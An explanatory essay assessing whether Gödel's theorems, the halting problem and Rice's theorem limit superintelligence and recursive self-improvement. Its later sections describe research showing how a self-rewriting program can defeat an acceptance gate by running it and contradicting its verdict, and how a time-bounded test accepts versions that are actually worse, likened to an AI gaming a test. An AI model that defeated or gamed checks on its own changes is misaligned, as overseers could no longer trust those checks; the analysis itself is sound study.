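# Claimed limits on superintelligence from Gödel, Rice, NP-hardness, Landauer and Penrose

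## What a limit on superintelligence would have to show

Superintelligence usually means an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Since the early days of computing, people have asked whether mathematics or physics rules out such a system, or at least limits how capable it could be. Five results or arguments come up most often: Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in logic, Rice's theorem about computer programs, the theory of NP-hard problems (for which nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly), Landauer's principle in physics, and the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that no computer program could reproduce human mathematical insight. Penrose's argument is itself disputed. The other four start from established results, but people disagree about what those results imply for machines.

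The claim reaches the general public in a strong form. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence"), a news article of 7 September 2026 that relays a piece from the French science site Futura, is a typical case. It starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish. The article argues that an artificial general intelligence would be a computing system, so Turing's result would apply to it too, and some problems would always remain out of its reach. It concludes that this refutes the "technological singularity", which it takes to be the idea that self-teaching machines will end up solving everything.

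In November, Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, made a physical version of the argument in a podcast interview. He argued that self-improving AI will level off for lack of chips, laboratories and factories, according to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026).

Most of the arguments had appeared together a decade earlier in Yampolskiy (2015), *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, which collected objections to the idea that software could go on improving itself. He begins with the physical limits on hardware's speed, communication and energy use. Other limits depend on the problem. Some problems have a best possible solution that can't be improved on, some are unsolvable, and some will probably only ever have approximate solutions. For software that rewrites itself, he cites Rice's theorem as an obstacle to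 testing whether an arbitrary new program is intelligent, and Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's, as an obstacle to a system trusting its own proofs. Other objections are much less formal. Undetected bugs might pile up from one generation to the next, or a system might outgrow its ability to understand itself. Yampolskiy also gives a short proof of his own that self-improvement is impossible.

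Yampolskiy's list is a useful but very uneven inventory. It includes both Rice's theorem of 1953 and a worry about bugs, and it does not mention Landauer's principle or Penrose's argument by name. Yampolskiy did not think the list settled the matter. He concluded that present systems are probably very far below the bounds, and that a process that eventually reached them would still look, from our present position, as if it were producing superintelligence.

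### Superintelligence and self-improvement

What a limit on superintelligence would have to show depends largely on how superintelligence is defined. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, a mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". This standard is comparative, so a superintelligence could fail at a great many things and still meet it by being much better than people.

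Critics often argue against something more demanding than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. LaForte, in *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*, holds that a superintelligence would have to find the formula for a new material on the first attempt, without experiments, and that this would require a perfect simulation of the known universe. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, in a remark that Slashdot carried in May 2025, denied that there could be an "automatic, omniscient, omnipotent solver of every problem". He is surely right, but Bostrom's definition doesn't require omniscience. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, says of Turing's result that unsolvable problems will stay unsolvable, but that superintelligence never required solving them.

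Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system builds a better successor, which is in turn better at building the next. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. In a 2015 paper, Yampolskiy distinguishes recursive self-improvement from other kinds by saying that the system "gets better at getting better". Adding memory does not qualify, because it does not make the system more skilled at improving itself. A program whose gains soon run out does not qualify either. Yampolskiy's example is an optimiser, a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. If it were run on its own code, it might gain 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more.

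Claims about limits on self-improvement tend to conflate its depth, speed and final level. Depth is the number of successive rounds that each yield a real gain. Speed is how quickly the rounds follow one another. The final level is how capable the last system is.

Whether self-improvement ever stops does not determine how far it goes. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whom Yampolskiy quotes, pointed out that a system might improve itself infinitely often while its total gain stays bounded. If the rounds bring gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the process never ends but the total never passes 1. Yampolskiy replied with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms also shrink towards zero but whose sum grows without limit. The sum grows very slowly, first passing 10 at the 12,367th term. A process could also stop after ten rounds and still have gone a long way, since ten doublings multiply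 an ability by 1,024. None of these totals depends on how long each round takes.

According to InternetUA, McGrew estimates that AI developers now use their chips for new discoveries at about 35 per cent of the optimal efficiency, and he thinks fully automated researchers could raise this to 90 per cent. That gain of roughly two and a half times could come very fast, but going from 90 to 99 per cent would add only another tenth. He therefore predicts high speed but little depth until somebody builds more hardware. The forecast uses no theorem, and its figures are one person's estimates.

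### Formal systems, programs and the halting problem

The mathematical arguments use terms from logic and computer science. A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting points, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Both must be exact enough for a computer to check any proof and list all the proofs one by one.

A small example is the proof that 1 + 1 = 2. Here s(x) means the number after x, so 1 is s(0) and 2 is s(s(0)). The two axioms are x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y). The proof starts from s(0) + s(0). The second axiom turns this into s(s(0) + 0), and the first turns that into s(s(0)), which is 2. Each step replaces one string of symbols with another by matching the pattern of an axiom, so someone can carry it out without knowing what a number is.

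A formal system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger demand. The German mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a consistent system that could prove every mathematical truth. Harper (2026) explains in *Infinities, impossibilities, and the man in the white linen suit* that with such a system, mathematicians could have handed their subject over to a clerk who follows instructions.

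Turing gave the clerk's work an exact form. His imaginary device, the Turing machine, has an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of symbol and internal state, the table specifies what to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next. Given enough time, a Turing machine can do whatever any modern computer program does, so for theoretical purposes a program and a Turing machine are the same thing.

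A function is computable if some program produces its correct value for every input in finitely many steps, with no limit on time or memory. Multiplication is computable, and so is the best move in chess, though no computer could finish an exhaustive search for it. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis. In Yampolskiy's version, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute a function on the whole numbers exactly when some Turing machine can. The thesis concerns what people can do by following a method, and there is still debate about whether it can be proved.

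Some functions are not computable. The standard example comes from the halting problem, which is to find one method that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. This can be very hard to determine even for a single program. For example, a program could search through the positive whole numbers for a case of aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and stop when it finds one. Determining whether it ever stops is equivalent to settling Fermat's Last Theorem, which was open from the seventeenth century until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. His proof implies that the program never stops.

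Turing proved that no method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose there were a perfect checker, H, that always finishes and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs for ever" when given the text of any program and any input. A programmer could then use H to build a second program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to check whether P halts with its own text as input, then does the opposite. D loops for ever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever".

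When D takes its own text as input, it loops if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever", so H is wrong either way. H has no third output, so the perfect checker cannot exist. Harper compares H to a fortune-teller whose customer hears each forecast and then deliberately does something else.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question like this undecidable because no single program correctly answers all of its infinitely many cases. The word does not apply to a single case. The Fermat program, for example, has a definite answer, which Wiles found. The proof also does not rule out a checker that sometimes outputs "don't know". The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* notes that programmers could write a series of such checkers, each settling more cases than the one before, though infinitely many cases would always remain.

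### Three tests for a claimed limit

Impossibility arguments are easy to produce. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Tegmark and colleagues, 2017) is a parody that argues in seven ways that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. Cranes and ships are larger, so each of the seven arguments must contain an error. Asking three questions exposes most of the errors in the arguments about superintelligence.

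A theorem cited as a limit on superintelligence must be shown to apply to a finite, fallible, physical system. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable concerns Turing machines, which have unlimited tape, unlike any real computer. A computer with n bits of memory and no outside input can be in only 2ⁿ different states. It either stops within 2ⁿ steps or returns to an earlier state and loops forever, so a large enough second computer could find out which by watching it. Strictly, the theorem therefore does not cover real computers. But even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This difficulty is practical, not logical, so a limit based on it requires a separate argument.

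A limit on superintelligence would also have to apply to systems that make mistakes. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that an accurate and trusted AI system cannot be a human-level reasoner. By "accurate" they mean that the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain, and by "trusted" that some group of people assume it is accurate. A "human-level" system has some chance of solving every case for which a person has a provable solution, so a single such case that it can never solve disqualifies it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these definitions are strict, and that looser but still useful versions of all three properties might be compatible. Their main theorem does not apply to a system that makes occasional mistakes, as people do, though they prove a similar result for systems that attach well-calibrated probabilities to their answers. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) found a wider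 problem in their survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, where several theorems were too specific or had hidden assumptions that narrowed their use.

A limit on superintelligence would have to bind machines more tightly than humans. Superintelligence is a comparison, so a barrier that stops both at the same place doesn't prevent a machine from being far ahead everywhere else. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye lists many of the same theorems as Yampolskiy and takes them to hold for every reasoner, evolved or engineered. He concludes that omniscience is impossible, but still expects enormous gains from machines that simply reason for longer and without fatigue. The programmer Winston Ewert argues in *Programmer* (2024) that people can only build halting detectors weaker than the ones in their own minds. Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind* (2025) gives a later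 account of his view. If he is right, the limit does bind machines more tightly. The Fermat program is an awkward case for his argument, though, because humans took more than three centuries to work out whether it halts.

An argument for a limit on superintelligence has to show roughly where the limit is, not only that one exists. A reader of *What are the limits of superintelligence?* agreed that limits exist, but objected that this implies nothing about how fast or how far a system could go. The same objection applies to any argument that concludes only that "there must be a limit somewhere". A limit matters to this debate only if it is close to the limits of human ability.

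Even an exactly located ceiling would matter only if it were close to human performance on work that people care about, such as science, engineering, or the design of the next AI system. Noughts and crosses has a ceiling that doesn't meet this condition. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and working through them shows that two careful players always draw. A child who has learned the right replies plays perfectly, and no superintelligence will ever beat that child. This limit is proven and permanent, but it is unimportant because people don't have noughts and crosses in mind when they talk about superintelligence. Checkers has the same kind of ceiling at a much higher level of play, and Yampolskiy cites it as a game that researchers have solved completely, so that no further improvement at it is possible.

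The five arguments concern different limits. People who cite Gödel's incompleteness theorems infer a limit on self-knowledge, namely that a reasoning system could never establish from the inside that its own reasoning is free of contradiction. Rice's theorem is supposed to limit the prediction of programs, including the program that a self-improving system is about to become. NP-hardness is cited as a limit on the classes of problem that any intelligence could solve in a usable time. Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing one bit of information, is cited as a limit on processing speed. Penrose's argument is about computability. If human mathematicians can grasp truths that no program could reach, then a machine will lack something that people have, however large and fast it is.

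## Gödel's theorems and complete self-knowledge

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about what formal systems can prove. Both apply to any consistent system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. The first incompleteness theorem is that every such system has a sentence about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives them in this form, which includes an improvement J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936.

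The first theorem needs all three conditions. A system that takes every sentence of arithmetic as an axiom is complete but inconsistent. A system whose axioms are all the true sentences of arithmetic is both complete and consistent, but no program can list those axioms. Other systems contain too little arithmetic for the theorem to apply, and some of these are complete, such as Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of addition without multiplication. Just seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication are enough for the first theorem, including the two that gave 1 + 1 = 2. The second theorem needs slightly more.

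### How the proof works

Gödel began by turning sentences into numbers. Any text on a computer is already a string of 0s and 1s, and Salehi (2014), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Phenomenon*, numbers such strings by putting a 1 in front, reading the result as a binary number and subtracting 1. The string 0110 becomes 10110, which is 22, so its code is 21. Reversing the steps recovers the string from its code. For the code 29, adding 1 gives 30, which is 11110 in binary, and removing the first 1 leaves 1110. A proof is a list of sentences, so it has a code too.

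Checking a proof then becomes a calculation. "Number x codes a proof of sentence number y" is a relation between two numbers, just as "x is a multiple of y" is. A system with enough arithmetic can prove this relation for each pair of numbers that has it, and disprove it for each pair that doesn't. It can also express "sentence number y is provable" as the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of sentence number y.

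The next step is to build a sentence linked to its own code number. Take the formula "filling the blank in formula number __ with that same number gives an unprovable sentence", and call its code number b. Putting b in the blank produces a sentence that is true exactly when the sentence made by putting b into the blank of formula number b is unprovable. These are the same sentence, which logicians call the Gödel sentence, G. G is a very long statement about whole numbers, and the system can prove that G is true if and only if G is unprovable in that system. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against taking too literally the common description of G as a sentence that asserts its own unprovability.

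Suppose the system proved G. That proof would have a code number, which the system could check, so it would also prove that G is provable. Since G is true exactly when it is unprovable, the system would then prove that G is false and contradict itself. A consistent system therefore never proves G, which means that G is true.

Suppose the system proved that G is false. It would then prove that some number codes a proof of G, even though it can also prove, for each individual number 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number doesn't code one. This is a serious defect but not a contradiction, because no single finite proof covers all the cases. Gödel had to assume something somewhat stronger than consistency to rule it out.

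Rosser removed the need for the stronger assumption. His sentence, R, is true exactly when every proof of R has a larger code number than some disproof of R. If a consistent system proved R, it could check the finitely many smaller numbers, find no disproof among them, and so disprove R. If it disproved R, it could check that no proof of R has a smaller number than the disproof. Any proof of R would then have a larger number, as R requires, so the system would prove R. Both cases contradict the system's consistency, so a consistent system neither proves nor disproves R.

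The second theorem follows from the first half of the argument about G. The system can carry out that half itself, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then G is true". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible if it is consistent.

The halting problem gives a shorter proof of a version of the first theorem, an argument Salehi traces to the logician Stephen Kleene. Suppose a sound system could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it runs forever. A computer could then decide whether any program halts by listing the system's proofs until it found the answer, which Turing showed no computer can do. So there is some program that runs forever but that the system cannot prove runs forever.

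### From incompleteness to a cap on intelligence

The argument for a limit on superintelligence starts from the premise that a machine is a formal system. The philosopher J. R. Lucas wrote in 1961 that a machine is essentially "a concrete instantiation of a formal system", a passage quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025). A consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove some truths, including its own consistency. The argument concludes that a machine's self-knowledge is incomplete and that this limits its intelligence. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), for example, calls its main result the "incompleteness of syntactic self-perception" and presents it as a fundamental limit with consequences for AI.

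Lucas's premise confuses two levels of description. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* objects that a computer is the physical basis of an artificial intelligence, not the intelligence itself. For example, a chip follows exact rules, and engineers can describe its behaviour in a consistent formal system, but a language model running on that chip may still answer that 7 × 8 is 54, then correct itself when a user objects. The model's answers are not the theorems of one consistent system, so Gödel's theorems don't apply to them. The theorems do apply to a theorem prover that the model uses as a tool, but the model can replace that tool with a stronger one.

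A defender of Lucas could reply that only the machine's settled answers should count, but Gödel's second condition can fail for those answers. When asked whether a program halts, a machine that can revise its answers could say "runs for ever", run the program in the background, and switch to "halts" if the program stops. It would eventually give the correct answer for every program, after at most one change, which no formal system can do. Nobody can tell in general whether a given "runs for ever" is final, so the settled answers of a fallible machine can include truths that no program could list with certainty.

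Even for a machine that is a formal system, "unprovable" means only unprovable in that system. In Wolchover's *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (2026), the logician Rachael Alvir points out that Gödel himself made this qualification in a footnote to the 1931 paper. Adding an unprovable sentence as an axiom makes it trivially provable, but in some cases mathematicians have found a real proof by other means.

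Goodstein's theorem is one of them. It concerns sequences that start with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step changes every 2 into a 3 and subtracts 1. The second writes the result in powers of 3, changes every 3 into a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it goes 4, 26, 41, 60, and takes more than 10 to the power 121,000,000 steps to reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, adds the principle of induction to the seven axioms. The usual axioms of set theory do prove Goodstein's theorem.

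Set theory also has truths that its usual axioms can't prove, and humans are no better placed than machines to prove them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these axioms are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics, and mathematicians would not now accept any proof of a truth beyond them as unproblematic. Lucas and later Penrose held that people can see such truths anyway, but most logicians reject their argument.

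A consistent system's inability to prove its own consistency is also a smaller gap in self-knowledge than it sounds. A contradictory system proves everything, including its own consistency, so a system's proof that it is consistent would be no evidence that it is. Better evidence has to come from outside the system. For Peano arithmetic, it includes Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 consistency proof, which uses a form of induction that goes beyond Peano arithmetic. Decades of use without a contradiction are also some evidence.

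*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a related argument about competence. It argues that an agent with limited resources has no general way to decide whether it, or a modified successor, meets a definition of general intelligence that covers tasks it has never seen, so plans for recursive self-improvement that depend on certifying this are ill-posed. But it grants that the agent can still improve on tasks it can observe. This concession matters more than the theorem, because engineers routinely improve machines by testing a new version against the old one, without certifying it for every future use. Löb's theorem creates a further difficulty for a system that must prove its successor sound, but a system that relies on tests doesn't need such a proof.

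That leaves the step from incomplete self-knowledge to capped intelligence, for which I know of no good argument.

Nobody has found a practical task that a system fails because it can't prove its Gödel sentence. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* points out that a self-improving system doesn't need to prove every theorem, and may not need to prove anything. The closest candidate comes from Claus Kiefer, a physicist whom Wolchover interviewed. He cites the undecidable question of whether certain atomic systems have an energy gap, which would let them settle into stable ground states. Kiefer attributes the undecidability to the assumption that space is continuous, and argues that a final theory should do without that assumption. If he is right, the undecidability comes from the mathematical model and doesn't apply to real atoms.

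### Adding the missing sentence again and again

One response to the second theorem is to add a system's consistency statement to it as an axiom. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "T₀ is consistent". T₁ cannot prove its own consistency either, so T₂ adds "T₁ is consistent", and so on. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) sets out this sequence. By the second theorem, each system is strictly stronger than the one before.

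The sequence can continue past the finite stages if its stages are numbered by ordinals, which are numbers for positions in a sequence. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite ordinals come ω (omega), ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω and ω × ω. The system at stage ω combines the axioms of all the finite stages. It proves that each of them is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency, so stage ω + 1 adds that as an axiom. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) describes extensions of this kind as relocating incompleteness without eliminating it.

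Turing studied these sequences in work published in 1939, hoping to avoid the effects of Gödel's theorem as far as possible. His main result was that each true sentence of the form "every whole number passes this mechanical check" has a proof in some version of stage ω + 1. Fermat's Last Theorem can be put in this form, and so can every Gödel sentence.

The qualification "some version" matters because stage ω has infinitely many axioms, which have to be described by a program that lists them, and different programs can list the same axioms. Michael Rathjen and Wilfried Sieg explain the trick in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions*, and show that it works even with an odd description of Peano arithmetic itself. Suppose the sentence to be proved is S, the claim that every number passes a certain check. A program can list the axioms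 of Peano arithmetic while checking the numbers one by one, and add the axiom 0 = 1 if any number fails.

If S is true, no number fails the check, and the program lists exactly the axioms of Peano arithmetic. If S is false, the list contains 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. The claim "this list is consistent" therefore implies S, and a system that adds the claim as an axiom can prove S in a few lines. But to know that the axiom is safe to add, one must already know that S is true, which is why *Truth and Turing* calls the apparent gain in mathematical knowledge "illusory".

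In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman extended the result to every true sentence of arithmetic by replacing the consistency claims with a stronger axiom at each stage, roughly that whatever the previous system proves about each number is true. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give simpler proofs and work out how many stages are needed. A sentence that starts with "for every number" and switches between "for every" and "there is" up to 2n times needs at most ωⁿ + 1 stages. Their proofs still depend on choosing the description of the stages to suit the sentence being proved.

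In Turing's theorem, a program can write a suitable description from the sentence alone, but the description is safe to use only if the sentence is true. No program can describe a single consistent path that proves every truth of the kind Turing considered, because the result would be a listable, consistent system with no missing Gödel sentence, which the first theorem rules out. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that complete paths do exist, but that they are so complicated that even a formula beginning "there is a set of numbers such that..." cannot define one.

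A machine can still progress through many stages, each of which makes its system stronger. Pakhomov and colleagues note that the number of stages reflects the strength of the resulting system when the ordinals are described naturally, rather than in a way rigged to contain the answer. Gödel's theorems guarantee a stronger system above every consistent one, so the sequence has no last stage. They do rule out a single program that progresses through the stages to reach every truth.

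### Self-description and self-prediction

Another argument that no system can fully know itself doesn't depend on proofs. In one form, a system's complete model of itself would have to include that model, which would have to include a model of the model, and so on without end. In another, a system would need all its memory to model itself and would have none left for anything else.

The regress doesn't arise for a program's own source code. A quine, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is a program that prints its own complete text without reading it from a file. The trick works in English too:

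> Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. There is no endless series of copies, because the quoted phrase does two jobs. It supplies the words of the instruction and also the words of the quotation. In the programming language Python, the same method gives a quine of 31 characters:

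`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, generalises this from printing to any computation. For any program that takes a text and some data as inputs, there is a second program that takes only the data and does exactly what the first would do if the text were the second program's own code. So a program can obtain its own code without outside help, and then count its instructions, search itself for errors or write a modified copy. Gödel's proof uses a similar construction, in which a formula receives its own code number. Since the incompleteness proof depends on this kind of self-reference, it would be odd to read it as showing that self-description is impossible.

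Knowing a program's code doesn't always tell you what the program will do. Suppose a forecaster could work out the answer of any yes-or-no program faster than the program itself. By Kleene's theorem, a programmer could write a program that obtains its own code, runs the forecaster on it and gives the opposite answer. The forecaster would finish before the program did, but its prediction would be wrong. So there is no general shortcut, and sometimes the only way to find out what a program will output is to run it.

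This limit applies to programs in general, but many particular programs are easy to predict. A chess program can print its reply to a move in advance and then play it, because nothing in its code makes it play a different move from the one it printed. People can often predict their own decisions too, and when they can't, they find out what they will decide when they make the decision.

The argument about memory is correct on one point. No system can keep, inside its own memory, a separate and exact record of every bit in every possible state, because a memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states and any smaller part of it has too few to record them all. But a system rarely needs such a record. A one-megabyte program takes up less than a ten-thousandth of a 16-gigabyte memory, and the system can look up any other part of its memory as needed. For a large AI model, whose learned parameters may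 fill most of the memory, the system or its engineers can copy everything to a second machine and examine the copy there.

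## Rice's theorem and predicting what a program will do

A system that is about to rewrite itself has to judge a program that hasn't run yet. Kleene's recursion theorem rules out a forecaster that predicts every program's answer before the program produces it, but the system might only need to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether the new version will ever make a certain kind of mistake. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that applies to nearly every question of this kind.

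The theorem is about semantic properties, which concern what a program does and not how its text is written. If two programs halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs whenever they halt, then either both have a given semantic property or neither does. "Doubles its input" and "never outputs a negative number" are semantic properties, but "contains fewer than 100 instructions" is not. A property is trivial if every program has it or no program does. Rice proved that for any non-trivial semantic property, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has the property.

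Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, also stated the result more bluntly, saying that no general method can extract any information from a program about the set of numbers it produces. He immediately added a qualification on which much of the argument about superintelligence depends: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

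### Why no checker works for every program

The usual proof shows that a checker for any such property would also solve the halting problem, which Turing had shown to be impossible. Suppose somebody had a program C that always finishes and correctly determines whether any given program doubles its input. To find out whether a program A halts on an input i, a programmer could write a new program, T, which takes a number n and does two things:

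1. Run A on i and ignore the result.
2. Output 2 × n.

If A halts on i, T reaches the second line whatever n is, so T doubles its input. If A runs forever on i, T never outputs anything, so it doesn't double its input. C's output for T therefore shows whether A halts on i. This doesn't require running T, because C needs only T's text, which is easy to write.

For example, suppose A searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. T then doubles n only if the search finds one. To judge correctly that T doesn't double its input, C would have to settle whether the theorem is true. Even a checker for a property as simple as doubling would have to be able to settle every question of this sort.

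The proof doesn't depend on doubling. For a different property, the programmer chooses a program B that has it and changes the second line to "run B on n". T then behaves exactly like B if A halts, and like a program that never outputs anything if A doesn't. This works whenever programs that never output anything lack the property. If they have it, the same argument applies to the opposite property, because swapping a checker's answers turns it into a checker for the opposite.

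### What the theorem leaves decidable

Many useful questions about programs fall outside Rice's theorem. A program can easily measure another program's length or search its text for a forbidden command. It can also find out what another program does within a time limit, such as whether it outputs 1 within a million steps, by running it for that long. Outputting 1 within a million steps isn't a semantic property, because a slow program can give the same outputs as a fast one but miss the limit.

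The theorem also does not rule out proofs about a particular program. A well-known example is the proof for the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always do what their specification requires. People guided the proof and a computer checked every step. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes, although no program can decide for every program whether it will crash. Klein and colleagues wrote that they could predict "precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation".

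They could do this partly because they had designed the kernel with the proof in mind. For example, they kept interrupts mostly switched off while the kernel ran, so that other activity would rarely interrupt an operation. Rice's theorem is about a checker that must handle any program, but engineers can choose to write programs that are easier to verify.

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use, though people have found errors in the unverified parts. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof assumes, including that the hardware works and that about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. These assumptions leave real gaps, but the gaps are unrelated to Rice's theorem.

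Such proofs used to take years of expert work, and with AI they now take much less. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote over three million lines of proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), agents used 1.6 million lines to verify xv6, a small operating system. Rice's theorem held throughout, so it can't be the reason such proofs were rare.

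### From Rice's theorem to a limit on self-improvement

The argument that Rice's theorem limits self-improvement has five steps:

1. Whether a rewrite is an improvement depends on what the new program does.
2. Some possible rewrites are improvements and others aren't.
3. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly judge every possible rewrite.
4. A self-improving system therefore can't tell whether its next rewrite is better.
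5. Self-improvement therefore fails.

The argument is sound up to and including its claim that no program can judge every rewrite, except that Rice's theorem doesn't cover speed, which isn't a semantic property. A rewrite that gives the same outputs in half the time is still a real improvement.

The mistake is to infer that a system can't judge its next rewrite because it can't judge every possible rewrite. The system can propose only rewrites that it is able to judge, much as the designers of seL4 chose a kernel design they could verify. Suppose that a program's score is the number it prints, and that the system starts as "print 1" and accepts only rewrites that consist of "print" and a larger number. This test rejects almost every possible improvement, including every clever one, but it never accepts a bad rewrite, and the system can keep improving forever.

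The final step is also wrong, because a system can improve without being certain that each change helps. If six changes in ten help, and each of the other four does as much harm as a helpful change does good, the system still improves on average.

### A check that must accept or reject

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly which guarantees are impossible. In its model, a self-improving system is a program p, and a proposed rewrite is another program q. A gate is a program that examines p and q and must always finish by answering "accept" or "reject". In practice, it might be a set of tests or an AI reviewer. An ideal gate would accept every rewrite that is better than p and no others.

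Their Theorem 1 is that no gate can do this. They use a simple score, in which a program gets 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0 and gets 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. By Kleene's theorem there is a rewrite q that obtains its own code, runs the gate on p and q, and sets its output according to the verdict. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is wrong in both cases. The same proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another.

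Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but their proof has the advantage of producing a specific rewrite, q, that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. They see the result as the formal counterpart of a familiar AI problem in which a system learns to satisfy a test instead of the purpose behind it. The parallel is fairly loose, because systems usually game a test by exploiting its flaws, whereas q defeats even a flawless-looking gate by running it and contradicting its verdict. A system that was really trying to improve would have no reason to propose q.

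Theorem 2 also rules out a weaker gate, which only has to search a list of proposals and return one improvement whenever the list contains any, even if the gate can read the code of the program that generates the list. For any such gate, there is a generator whose first proposal, q, runs the gate on the generator's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate returned q and 1 if it didn't. Every other proposal on the list is p. If the gate returns q, then q is no better than p. If it doesn't, q is the only improvement on the list and the gate has missed it.

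Theorem 1 also rules out a gate that tosses coins, always finishes and errs at most a third of the time. If one existed, an ordinary program could work through all the possible tosses and take the more likely verdict, which would make that program the perfect gate the theorem forbids. Keeping the gate's code secret makes a bad rewrite harder to find, but one still exists. Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult a human, because a human isn't a program that always finishes. If some program could reproduce the human's verdicts, though, the theorem would apply to the human too.

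Theorem 3 restores the guarantee by setting limits. The searcher considers a fixed number of candidates, and allows a fixed number of steps to generate each one and T steps to test it. It runs everything and returns the first candidate that scores higher than p within T steps. It always finds such a candidate if there is one, and never returns one that fails the test. The contrary rewrite no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. The search takes more than T steps, so the rewrite runs out of time and scores 0.

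This guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 how far that score can differ from the true one. In an example with eight tasks, the correct answer is always 1. The true score counts all correct answers, and the bounded score counts only those that arrive within T steps. Version i of the program immediately answers 1 on the first i tasks and 0 on the last i tasks. On the tasks in between, it waits for T + 1 steps and then answers 1.

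| Version | Correct in time (bounded score) | Correct but late | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Each new version replaces two slow correct answers with one fast correct answer and one wrong one. The gate accepts all four rewrites because the bounded score rises from 0 to 4, even though the true score falls from 8 to 4. This happens without any attempt to fool the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the tests with a longer limit, which would count the late answers again. However, if late answers are useless to the people using the program, it has improved.

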